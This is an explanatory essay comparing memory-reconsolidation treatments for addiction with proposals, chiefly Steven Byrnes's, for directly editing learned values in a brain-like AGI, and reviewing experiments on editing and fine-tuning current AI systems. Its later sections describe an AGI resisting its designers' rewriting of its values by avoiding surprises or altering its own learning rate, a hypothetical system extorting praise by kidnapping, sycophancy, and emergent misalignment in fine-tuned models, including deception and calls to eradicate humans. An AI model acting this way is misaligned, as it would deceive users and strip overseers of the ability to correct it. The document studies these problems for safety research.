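*A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* describes a test of this idea in rats. The experimenters injected the rats with cocaine or the prescription stimulant methylphenidate an hour before each extinction session. The treated rats returned to cocaine-seeking less after time had passed, in a different place, and after another dose of cocaine. The benefit extended to cocaine cues that had not appeared during extinction, and it held when treatment began after 28 days of abstinence. The same team's earlier procedure, which used a cue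 as the reminder, had neither advantage.

In another experiment that Milton describes, rats received one reminder with cocaine and then garcinol, and several cocaine cues lost some of their influence at once. The human fear experiment that used the shock itself as a reminder had a similarly broad effect.

This breadth is attractive, but few doctors would give cocaine to someone trying to stop taking it. Sun and colleagues warn that even a substitute drug might strengthen the addiction. People on methadone maintenance partly avoid this problem because they already take an opioid daily as treatment.

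Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a study of 87 men who took methadone for heroin dependence. One group took only methadone. The others also had extinction sessions three times a week for four weeks, either 10 minutes or six hours after a dose. Over the next six months, heroin cues provoked less craving in the 10-minute group, but not in the six-hour group.

The six-hour group is a useful control because both groups had the same amount of extinction. But methadone levels in the body change over those six hours, so the drug was affecting the two groups differently during extinction. Any resulting difference in learning could be mistaken for evidence of a period when the memory is vulnerable.

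### Craving, reported use and verified abstinence

Most human trials of these methods measure craving in the laboratory. Participants look at pictures or a video of the drug, then say how much they want it. In some trials, participants report how much they have smoked or drunk since the treatment, but few trials check these reports against a biological measure such as carbon monoxide in the breath. Someone who reports less craving in the laboratory may still relapse a month later.

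The best-known trial used retrieval-extinction, the drug-free method that works unreliably for fear. In 2012 Xue and colleagues used it to reduce drug-seeking in rats, then tried it on people with heroin addiction. The patients had a brief reminder of heroin, waited 10 minutes and went through a long extinction session with heroin cues. They reported less craving in response to these cues 1, 30 and 180 days later. Patients who had a long delay between the reminder and extinction did not get the same benefit, as reconsolidation theory predicts.

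Six months is a long follow-up, but Sun and colleagues point out that the main human outcome was craving, not verified relapse. According to Raw Story's *Manipulating memory to treat addiction* (2012), the patients stayed in hospital for detoxification throughout the study, although Milton calls them outpatients. If they were in hospital, the trial did not test for renewal in the places where they had used heroin.

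Germeroth, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Brief Memory Updating Intervention on Smoking Behavior*, also measured smoking behavior afterwards. They recruited 88 smokers who wanted treatment. On two consecutive days, one group watched a five-minute video about smoking and the other a neutral video. Both groups then had the same extinction session.

The group that had watched the smoking video reported smoking fewer cigarettes a day at two weeks and at one month. *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, a 2018 meta-analysis, lists no difference between the groups in craving or breath carbon monoxide at two weeks, but both were lower in the video group at one month. Cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, did not differ at one month. Carbon monoxide leaves the body within about a day, while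 cotinine lasts for several days, so a person who smoked less just before the visit could lower their carbon monoxide without much changing their cotinine. The trial is fairly good evidence that people smoked somewhat less for a month, but it does not show that the video reminder helped them quit.

A second trial with smokers did not find the benefit. *A novel stress-based intervention reduces cigarette use in non-treatment seeking smokers* (2022), by Barnabe, Gamache and colleagues including Karim Nader, reports on 76 smokers divided among four groups. According to Milton, a reminder before extinction did not reduce smoking, but a stressful task before extinction did. These smokers were not trying to quit, and the groups were small, so the trial is not a close repeat of the one by Germeroth and colleagues. Still, the result suggests that anything that improves extinction might produce an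 apparent benefit, whether or not it changes the original memory.

The procedure has even made nicotine seeking worse in rats. In *Detrimental Effects of a Retrieval-Extinction Procedure on Nicotine Seeking*, Struik, De Vries and Peters (2019) tried to repeat the 2012 result for cocaine and extend it to nicotine. *Targeting the Reconsolidation of Licit Drug Memories to Prevent Relapse* describes the nicotine experiment, in which rats had a 10-minute reminder, a 10-minute wait and an hour of extinction in each of 16 sessions. The reminded rats took longer to stop seeking nicotine than rats that had only extinction, and they also sought it more in a later test of spontaneous recovery. Each reminder may have strengthened the memory instead of weakening it, which would also be a risk for patients who had repeated sessions.

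Other ways of interfering with a recalled memory have had mixed results. Milton describes a trial in which hazardous drinkers were given a reminder, then saw disgusting pictures and tasted a very bitter liquid. They were still drinking less nine months later. But in *Craving on the move*, a 2024 trial, 42 smokers who did a distracting task after recalling their smoking memories did no better than 39 who did an undemanding one. The two groups reported similar craving and similar numbers of cigarettes, and relapsed at a similar rate over three months. Both groups improved, so without the comparison group the distracting task would have looked effective.

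A recent trial with methamphetamine users has a better design for testing the theory. *Effect of conditioned stimuli-triggered memory retrieval-extinction in patients with methamphetamine use disorder* compares extinction 10 minutes after a reminder, extinction six hours after a reminder, and extinction with no reminder. It measures self-reported craving, the stress hormone cortisol and bodily arousal, so even a clear benefit would not show that patients used less methamphetamine.

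### Propranolol in cocaine users and smokers

Saladin and colleagues gave 50 cocaine users a 20-minute reminder of cocaine, and about half then took 40 mg of propranolol. Milton counts this as one of two trials in which propranolol disrupted cocaine memories after a cue. But everyone had the reminder, so the trial could not show that propranolol's effect depended on it. The drug might instead have calmed people who were likely to react strongly to cocaine cues.

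Results in smokers conflict. Pachas and colleagues gave 54 smokers either propranolol or no active drug before reminding them of smoking. A week later, the groups did not differ in craving, heart rate, sweating or muscle response to a script about smoking. In *Neural substrates of propranolol-induced impairments in the reconsolidation of nicotine-associated memories*, 52 male smokers took propranolol or a placebo before a reminder, and those who took propranolol reported less craving. Brain scans showed a change in how two regions worked together, but they cannot show whether a smoking memory had changed.

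Milton suggests that smokers may need nicotine itself as a reminder, because smoking produces such strong sensations inside the body. Xue, Deng and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effect of Selective Inhibition of Reactivated Nicotine-Associated Memories With Propranolol*. Smokers who took propranolol an hour before nicotine later craved cigarettes less than smokers who took it six hours after. Milton adds that they also smoked less. Both groups took propranolol, so a general effect of the drug probably doesn't explain the difference. But only the first group had propranolol in the body when they took nicotine. This might have made the nicotine less enjoyable, in which case the reduced craving would come from a new experience rather than a disrupted memory. A group that took propranolol just after the nicotine would help to separate these explanations.

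### Ketamine and heavy drinking

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors and is safe enough for people at doses below those used in surgery. In *Ketamine can reduce harmful drinking by pharmacologically rewriting drinking memories*, Das, Gale and colleagues (2019) gave it to heavy drinkers just after reminding them of beer. The 90 volunteers drank an average of 74 UK units (nearly 600 grams) of alcohol a week, but had no diagnosis of alcohol addiction and were not looking for treatment.

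On the first day, each volunteer rated pictures of drinks and then drank a glass of beer. Two days later, two groups of 30 repeated the procedure with beer in front of them, but the experimenters withheld it just when the volunteers expected to drink it, to produce a prediction error. The remaining 30 did the procedure with orange juice. Five minutes later, everyone began a 30-minute infusion of either ketamine or a salt solution.

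| Reminder | Infusion | Units a week at the start | Fall by day 10 | Fall as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | Ketamine | 86.7 | 23.5 | 27% |
| Orange juice | Ketamine | 66.2 | 13.6 | 21% |
| Beer | Salt solution | 69.4 | 4.9 | 7% |

On day 10, only the group that had received both the beer reminder and ketamine reported less urge to drink a beer placed in front of them and less enjoyment when they drank it. They also reported fewer drinking days. The difference between the groups in weekly consumption was barely significant (p = 0.049).

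If the beer reminder alone had been enough, the salt-solution group should have improved as much as the group that received both the reminder and ketamine. The orange-juice group should also have done so if ketamine alone had been enough. This second comparison matters more, because ketamine has several effects that could reduce drinking without changing any particular memory.

*Treating addiction with an addictive drug* (Hakami, 2026) lists three such effects: ketamine promotes the growth of new synapses, relieves depression, and can produce an intense experience that changes how people see themselves and their drug use. Ketamine also acts on opioid receptors. Trials without any memory reminder suggest that some of these effects matter. *Psychedelic therapy in the treatment of addiction* describes a trial of 40 people with alcohol dependence who had talking therapy with one infusion of either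 ketamine or midazolam. Those who received ketamine were more likely to stay abstinent and took longer to relapse. *Ketamine's Therapeutic Role in Substance Use Disorders* describes the first published trial, a Russian study from 1992 in which 60 of 86 men reported a year's abstinence after ketamine treatment, compared with 24 of 100 who had the usual treatment.

The orange-juice group also reduced its drinking, by 13.6 units, so ketamine alone probably explains much of the effect. Adding the beer reminder to ketamine was associated with a further reduction of 9.9 units, but the group given both drank the most at the start and so had more room to fall. Relative to each group's starting level, the extra benefit was about seven percentage points. People who are drinking unusually heavily when a study begins also tend to drink less later without any treatment. Das and colleagues acknowledge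 this possibility but think it unlikely, since the same group also enjoyed beer less and drank on fewer days.

Das and colleagues also measured ketamine in the blood. Among people who had the beer reminder, those with higher levels drank less by day 10 (a correlation of −0.54). In the orange-juice group the correlation was −0.18. They take this as strong evidence that ketamine acted on the recalled memory. But each group had fewer than 30 people with usable blood samples, and a rough test of the difference between the two correlations gives p = 0.13. Heavy drinkers may also process ketamine differently, so a low blood level might partly reflect heavier drinking.

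The orange-juice control does not rule out the possibility that the volunteers came to associate beer with a bad experience. Ketamine can be disorienting and unpleasant, and only the beer-reminder groups had been thinking about beer shortly before their infusion. Patients in the 1992 trial were meant to form this kind of association when they smelled and tasted alcohol under ketamine. It would be new learning and need not involve reconsolidation. Adding a group that received ketamine six hours after the beer reminder would help to test this, because the memory should have settled by then, although the beer would also be less fresh in their minds.

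The volunteers were not told which infusion they were getting, but the experimenters knew, and people can often tell ketamine from salt solution. This weakens the comparison with the salt-solution group more than the comparison between the two ketamine groups.

The longer-term results are also less clear than the main finding. At nine months, the group given both the reminder and ketamine had halved its drinking, from about 84 to 41 units a week. But the other two groups had also cut down, and by then all three reported drinking similar amounts. Only 56 of the 90 volunteers were still answering, and Das and colleagues suggest that those who stayed were the ones who had responded well. The trial therefore showed an early advantage from the reminder, but did not show that it lasted. All the drinking figures were self-reported.

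If ketamine worked by blocking NMDA receptors during reconsolidation, other drugs that block them should also help. Milton lists nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, as a success in hazardous drinkers. The 2018 meta-analysis reports no overall change in drinking ten days after that treatment. Drinking fell only among people who received the gas and said the reminder had surprised them, a subgroup the researchers defined after the experiment.

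Das, Hindocha and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the translational feasibility of pharmacological drug memory reconsolidation blockade with memantine*, had earlier tested memantine, another NMDA-receptor blocker, in 59 smokers on the day they planned to quit. One group took memantine with a reminder of smoking, one took it without the reminder, and one had the reminder with a placebo. According to Milton, memantine given with a reminder did not reduce later smoking. This may be because memantine blocks the receptors differently from ketamine, but the result would also be expected if ketamine reduces drinking mainly through its other effects.

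## What would be the equivalent procedure in a brain-like AGI?

In animals and people, an experimenter can change a learned value only indirectly, by prompting its recall and hoping that a drug or new learning alters the memory before it is stored again. Engineers who built an AGI on similar learning algorithms could read and change the stored values directly. The most developed proposal for doing this comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build brain-like AGI. No such system exists yet, so everything said about one here is argument by analogy.

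### Byrnes's picture of the brain and of the machine

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has fully worked out. Such a system learns a model of the world, imagines plans in it, and chooses among them using values shaped by past rewards. In the brain, the world model is mainly in the cortex. Another part, roughly the basal ganglia, gives each thought a learned value, which Byrnes calls its valence. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function, which scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and also covers various social drives. In PVLV, the learned values are in the amygdala, but the division of labour is similar.

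Beliefs and desires change through separate learning processes. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates a person's world model without changing what they want, whereas trying a new hobby and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

An AGI's designers would write its reward function. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes describes it as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill with whatever they like. He says nobody knows what to put there to make the system care whether people live or die. Leaving the slot empty would not help, because motives have to come from some reward. If the reward for MuZero, a game-playing program, were always zero, it would make random moves forever.

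*The technical alignment problem*, part of a series that Byrnes first published in 2022, distinguishes two ways alignment can fail. The reward function may not track what the designers intended, or the value the system gives an imagined plan may not match the reward function. Editing a learned value directly is tempting because it bypasses the reward function.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's language models produce skilful outputs almost always because a person would have written something similar, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce them as part of a plan it wanted to carry out. If he is right, experiments that edit language models are only indirect evidence about editing a brain-like AGI.

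### Waking up in love with the moon

Byrnes set out his plan in 2023 with a thought experiment. Suppose a woman suddenly finds the moon wonderful. In his main version, this is because someone she idolises praised it to her, but he later said that an extremely happy dream about the moon could have the same effect. She now spends evenings looking at it, collects moon-themed cards and volunteers for a lunar mission. She would be very upset to hear that a villain planned to blow it up.

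Nobody taught her to want any of these things. Byrnes explains these preferences by assuming that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. If the moon makes up half of the thought of a moon poster, raising the moon's value from 0 to 1 raises the poster's by 0.5. Byrnes is less sure about the villain's plan, but suggests that it seems bad because the moon in it is there and then gone, and the brain's learning signal responds to such changes.

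Valuing the moon in this way is odd, because the moon is neither an action that a person can choose nor a state of the world that a person can try to bring about. Byrnes thinks that brains assign values to bare concepts anyway, and that this ability is part of the learning algorithm. Reasoning does not remove the ability, because anyone who keeps asking why they should do something eventually reaches a thought that just seems good or bad.

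In the AGI version, the target concept is human flourishing instead of the moon. A system that has taken in a great deal of human language must have some concept of human flourishing, or it could not understand the phrase. Engineers would find the pattern of activity that represents the concept and set its value very high. They might also set every other value to zero.

Engineers could look for the concept of human flourishing by showing the system videos and recording which units are active when a character says "human flourishing". Those units might instead represent a person saying the words in a video, so Byrnes would check when else they become active and what they connect to. He chose human flourishing partly because it corresponds to recognisable situations. A concept such as "I am being sincerely helpful" would be harder to locate, because engineers would have to record the system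 while it was being sincere, and they could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it was.

Setting all its other values to zero might make the system incompetent. It could in principle reason that recharging its battery serves human flourishing, but a real planner needs to store how valuable useful steps are instead of working it out each time. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the system learns new ones for whatever serves the new goal. Some of these new values could later compete with the goal.

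The plan has a critical period, unrelated to unstable memories. The engineers must act after the system understands the concept but before it is able and willing to undermine them.

### Why the plan is only mediocre

Byrnes calls it a "mediocre-but-not-totally-doomed plan". In 2023 he had no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it would fail. His main worry was that "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, which may stop fitting together as the system learns more or considers stranger plans. For example, the system might prevent people from changing themselves with new technology because the result no longer looked human enough. Its motives would also be unlike those of any person or animal, so nobody could draw on experience to guess what else might go wrong.

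By 2025 he was more pessimistic. He argued that the concept seems safer than it is because people use their own innate reactions to judge whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, so their answers tend to agree with what they find good. The edited system would lack those reactions and would have to judge a new case by how well it matched the system's old associations.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene. He would start from human social drives, especially those that make other people's happiness and approval rewarding. He hopes a system with suitable versions of these drives would take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

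Some readers think Byrnes is too pessimistic about concepts. One argued that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture. For most of history few people objected to slavery, even when they lived beside it, so instinct alone does not explain why people object now. Byrnes answered that language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate people, and that he does not expect the most powerful future systems to learn that way. He also conceded that he may have been thinking about part of the question wrongly.

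Another reader objected to the moon example, arguing that a person who cannot tell the moon from a paper disc on the ceiling will protect the disc. If a friend points out the mistake, the person will judge the correction by their existing values, under which the disc counts as the moon. Byrnes had relied on the same mechanism to argue that an edited system would not fool itself, since it would judge any plan to do so by its existing values. He agreed that an edited AGI could end up protecting the wrong thing.

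John Wentworth, who proposed a similar edit in 2022, expects a single learned structure to contain both beliefs and desires, whereas Byrnes expects two connected structures. If Wentworth is right, engineers may find no separate number for how much the system values the moon, and the edit becomes much harder to define.

### The four steps, side by side

| Step in the brain | Counterpart in a brain-like AGI | Main difference |
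|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Present examples of the concept and record which units are active | Recording finds the value without changing it |
| Destabilisation | None needed | Engineers can write to a weight at any time |
| Drug or new learning | Replace the weight with a chosen number | Engineers set the exact size of the change |
| Restabilisation | None needed | The new number takes effect at once |

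The reminder is the step with the closest counterpart in a brain-like AGI. In the experiments by Doyère and colleagues, playing one sound determined which of two fears the drug would weaken. Similarly, showing an AGI examples of a concept would determine which value the engineers edit. Like the experimenters, the engineers would be unsure exactly what the reminder had brought up. In rats, a reminder in a similar room left the original fear intact, and the examples could mislead engineers in much the same way.

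Destabilisation has no counterpart because ordinary computer memory can be rewritten at any time. If an edit failed, it would be because engineers had changed the wrong weight or misunderstood what it did, not because a reminder had failed to destabilise the memory.

An engineer could cut a value in a brain-like AGI by a tenth or reverse its sign, whereas no dose of propranolol sets a fear to a chosen level. However, knowing what a number means is much harder than reading it. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* warns that some learned skills, such as those of a charismatic salesperson, may have no simple description. It adds that engineers would face millions of entries, and that the system would keep changing while they worked.

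Engineers could save a copy of the AGI before the edit and restore it if the result was bad, which no drug trial can do with a person. They could also run edited and unedited copies in identical situations, whereas the treated and untreated groups in human studies often differed in more than the treatment, as in the ketamine trial with heavy drinkers. These options assume that the AGI runs on ordinary digital hardware. An AGI that stored its learning in the physical state of specialised components might be harder to copy.

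### Three ways to lower a value of 0.89

Suppose an AGI has learned in its training setting that praise from users leads to reward, and its concept of praise has the same acquisition weight as the tone, 0.89. The designers decide that the AGI flatters people too much. They have three options, and the two-weight example gives the result of each.

They could continue training in the same setting and stop rewarding praise. As with the tone, this extinction would bring the net value to 0 in that setting and leave it at 0.89 everywhere else.

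They could make a value edit, cutting the acquisition weight from 0.89 to 0.2. This makes the net value 0.2 in every setting, without any further experience. They might not want to go to 0, since praise carries some information about whether the system has been useful.

Or they could change the reward function so that praise no longer counts. This has no effect at first, because the reward function trains the learned values but does not replace them. The system still values praise at 0.89 until it next receives some and gets no reward. After that, the value of praise in that setting falls, as the tone's did during extinction.

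| Change | Acquisition weight | Opposing weight in the training setting | Net value in the training setting | Net value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Further extinction | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Value edit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New reward function, before new experience | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| New reward function, after long experience in training | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
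| Value edit after extinction | 0.2 | 0.89 | −0.69 | 0.2 |

A new reward function eventually produces the same learned values as extinction in the training setting. Its advantage is that the system carries it everywhere, so if the system keeps learning after release, its value for praise will fall in each new place. The risk is that it will still act on the old drive on the first few occasions in each place. Editing the learned value works from the first occasion, but if the old reward function stays, the system will start to relearn the old value.

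The last row shows that the order matters. If the engineers extinguish the drive first, the opposing weight remains when they cut the acquisition weight, and the system then dislikes praise in the training setting. If they tested it only there, they would conclude that they had cut too far, although the value elsewhere is the one they chose.

The case for editing over extinction depends on the system storing two weights, but Byrnes describes something closer to one value per concept. In his example, a child who gets sick after eating too many sweets comes to dislike the idea of eating lots of sweets, because the new experience changes the old value. If a brain-like AGI worked like that and ignored its surroundings, extinction in one setting would lower the value in every setting, and editing would mostly save time.

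Even with one value per concept, extinction can leave part of the drive in place if the system also assigns a value to the setting. Suppose the setting starts at 0 and the system adds its value to that of praise, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. Each unrewarded occasion lowers both values by the same amount until they sum to 0, with praise at about 0.45 and the setting at about −0.45. Outside the training setting, praise is still worth about 0.45. An edit would therefore have some advantage over extinction even without a separate opposing weight, but a smaller one than with it.

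### Would a lock on learned values help?

Engineers can change a weight without a period of instability, but the system's own learning also changes its weights. If it keeps learning after release, any experience could shift its values, including a conversation with one manipulative user. Designers might therefore lock the learned values by setting their learning rate to zero, and unlock them only in certain conditions. On the prediction-error account of reconsolidation, the brain similarly keeps memories stable until a surprise makes them modifiable.

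Byrnes gives a reason to want something between constant updating and none. If values keep updating, they come to match the reward function ever more closely, including its loopholes. He imagines a system rewarded for positive feedback that kidnaps people's families to extort it from them. If values stop updating for good, they may lose their intended meaning as the system's understanding of the world changes. Locking values but sometimes allowing updates might limit both problems.

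Byrnes suspects that human compassion already works partly like this. In his account, the brain's learning rate for recognising other people's feelings is zero except when a person is physically present. People can therefore think about an absent friend and feel for her without gradually learning that her feelings don't matter. Byrnes presents this hypothesis as simplified.

A lock would also make the system's values easier to check. If they could change only during known periods, engineers would need to re-examine them only after each period. Without a lock, engineers might have to keep pausing the system to study it, and Byrnes expects a firm that did this to lose out to a careless competitor.

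However, a lock protects bad values as well as good ones. Byrnes thinks a phobia can persist because the thought of a spider sets off an alarm by itself, and no separate signal tells the brain that the spider was harmless. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had overstated the link between pausing updates and normal human kindness. He now thinks pausing by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion.

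If surprise opens the lock, anyone who can surprise the system can open it, including users, rival companies and other AI systems. An outsider might exploit this with mild surprises, which in the latent-cause model can change an old weight more than large ones do. Using the earlier settings, suppose an outsider arranges for each outcome to fall just 0.3 short of what the system currently expects. If the old cause starts each occasion with a probability of 0.8, it remains the most likely explanation throughout, and nine such experiences reduce a weight of 0.89 to 0.44. A therapist might also use a series of mild surprises to try to weaken a fear, so a lock that allowed the treatment would also allow the attack.

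The system could also control when its learned values can be rewritten. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become someone who craves them, and he expects that an AGI with long-term goals would usually protect its current values in the same way. It could do this by avoiding surprises, or more directly by changing its own learning rate. That would be welcome if its values were good, but if they were not, its designers might never be able to rewrite them.

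If he has to choose, Byrnes currently prefers to let values keep updating, as human values do, and to rely on the system's foresight to preserve the ones that matter to it. This works only if the system's values are already good when it starts preserving them. A lock that opened only with the engineers' permission would stop outsiders from using surprise to change the system's values. It would have little in common with reconsolidation, because it would open based on who had access rather than what the system had experienced. The engineers could still choose the wrong value, and someone could steal their access.

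## Could such an edit change one learned drive and leave the rest alone?

A precise cut in the value of praise, from 0.89 to 0.2, is not necessarily selective. The edit works as intended only if the engineers have found the concept of praise and not something similar, no drive they want to keep depends on the same value, and the system has no other reason to flatter people.

### How an edit to praise could miss

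Suppose the engineers show the AGI conversations in which users thank it, and record which units are active. Those units might represent a polite tone or the end of a task rather than praise. Lowering their value would then be mis-targeting, because it would leave the liking for praise at 0.89 and make the system care less about politeness or finishing its work.

An edit to the right concept can still affect other drives if thoughts take their value from the concepts in them, as Byrnes assumes. Suppose praise makes up half of the thought of flattering a user and half of the thought of pointing out a user's serious mistake and being thanked for it. The edit lowers the value of praise by 0.69, so both thoughts lose about 0.35. The system flatters less, but it is also less motivated to point out serious mistakes.

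Or the edit may succeed but leave a second copy of the drive in place. Agreeing with users has often led to praise, so agreement may have gained a value of its own. Opening each reply with a compliment may have become a habit that doesn't depend on expecting praise. The lever pressing that persisted in rats despite MK-801 is a similar case.

Nobody can run these tests on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tried to change single tendencies in present AI systems.

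### An agent with a pull towards cheese

An early attempt at such an edit used a small neural network that solves mazes on a screen. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed near the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had learned two drives.

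In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the part of the network that drew it towards cheese. About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 channels, each a small map of the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that seemed to mark where the cheese was.

To check this, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move still changed in 11%, which should not happen if the channels carry only the cheese's location. The channels therefore mostly carry that location, with something else mixed in.

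The researchers could then redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made it walk to the matching spot and ignore the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the cheese worked better than either. The network must therefore contain other cheese-seeking machinery that the researchers had not found, which is the surviving-copy problem in a very simple system.

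They also tried to remove the agent's pull toward the cheese. They recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present and subtracted the activity with it absent. Subtracting this difference, the "cheese vector", from the network's activity as the agent moved made it much less likely to head for the cheese. In most mazes they examined closely, the agent then behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. That suggests the edit stopped the agent from detecting the cheese rather than weakening its drive to reach it. In the praise example, this would be like stopping the AGI from noticing that a user had thanked it.

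A similar vector increased the pull towards the corner, and when the researchers applied both edits together, each had its usual effect, which suggests the edits were somewhat selective. But subtracting the corner vector did not weaken that pull.

### Changing one fact in a language model

These edits lasted only while the researchers kept applying them. Other researchers have changed the stored weights of language models. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues altered a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked directly, an edited model would usually still place the Louvre in Paris. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that this test made the edits look more selective than they were. If the prompt first mentioned the Eiffel Tower's new location, the edited model tended to place other landmarks in Rome as well.

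The same kind of spillover could occur when editing a learned drive for praise, although a drive is not a fact. An edited AGI might seem as honest as before in ordinary conversations and behave differently only in those where praise had already come up.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Developers more often change a language model's behavior by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that humans should be eradicated. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

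Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, but good advice did not. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a tool that splits the activity into about 2.1 million features. One feature, called the "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Increasing it made the original model malicious, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Perhaps the training mostly strengthened a type of character the model already represented, and the flawed code came with that character.

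If so, the effect is spillover through a shared cause. Several later studies found it less uniform than it first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 freely available models became consistently misaligned. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary conversations, and only one of six fine-tuned models was clearly affected. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, influenced how easily the misalignment could be reversed.

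In the largest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the behaviour could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible score. Model averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the spread came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

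Each combination had only one training run. The most affected model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mere mistakes. The least affected model may have changed less because the training method could reach only part of its unusual design.

An average can also hide a large change. One model scored only 0.079 overall, but its score for deception rose by 0.425. The short list of questions used in most earlier studies would often miss such a change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models that did equally badly on that list, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

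Some of the spread is predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training examples. Less similar questions tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that an edit to praise would leak mainly into whatever the system represents as similar to praise, which may not be what a person would consider similar.

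Li and colleagues also tested, in effect, what happens when such an edit is mis-targeted. Earlier work had suggested that misaligned models share one internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can add or remove. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction calculated from that model reduced the figure to 1.30%, but removing the direction calculated from a copy of the same original model fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the starting rate.

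### Turning down sycophancy

The experiments closest to the praise example concern sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers find one by prompting a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and taking the difference between its average activity in the two cases. Subtracting the vector while the model answers should reduce the trait.

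They also proposed adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If the training examples are sycophantic, the added vector already supplies the sycophancy, so training should write less of it into the weights. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether this leaves other behaviour alone. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or of hallucination (making things up), with and without the added vector. The table gives results for the strongest setting, and its last two columns show how often the models complied with a standard set of harmful requests.

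| Trait and model | Trait score with the vector | Harmful compliance without the vector | Harmful compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

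Without the vector, every trait score was between 89% and 100%. The hallucination vector therefore changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and part of it may just be that the vector prevented damage the hallucination examples would have done. The sycophancy vector had smaller side effects, but they differed between models and tests. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on the standard set did not change, while compliance on another set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

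General knowledge and coherence barely changed in any of these runs, so engineers who checked only those and the target trait would have missed every change in the last column. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large falls for hallucination appeared in all three models.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover between 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised one trait at a time in three models, using instructions, examples or one of two kinds of training, then scored all the others. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target. Sycophancy tended to rise and fall with narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking.

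That grouping is mildly encouraging, because reducing a liking for praise might also reduce power-seeking. But most of these runs raised traits, and with ordinary fine-tuning, the effect of one trait on another was a poor guide to the reverse effect (a correlation of 0.18). Some spillover was also undesirable, as training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

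As a control, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples meant to teach no trait. In the model they examined most closely, this moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. Much of the apparent side effect of changing a particular trait may therefore come from further training of any kind. They think such training partly undoes the model's earlier training as an assistant. An edit that changes one number directly, without training, should avoid this.

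Spillover was hard to predict. The best predictor of spillover in one model was the result of the same experiment in other models, with a correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model that saw only the test materials, had a correlation of about 0.35.

### What a separate value component would change

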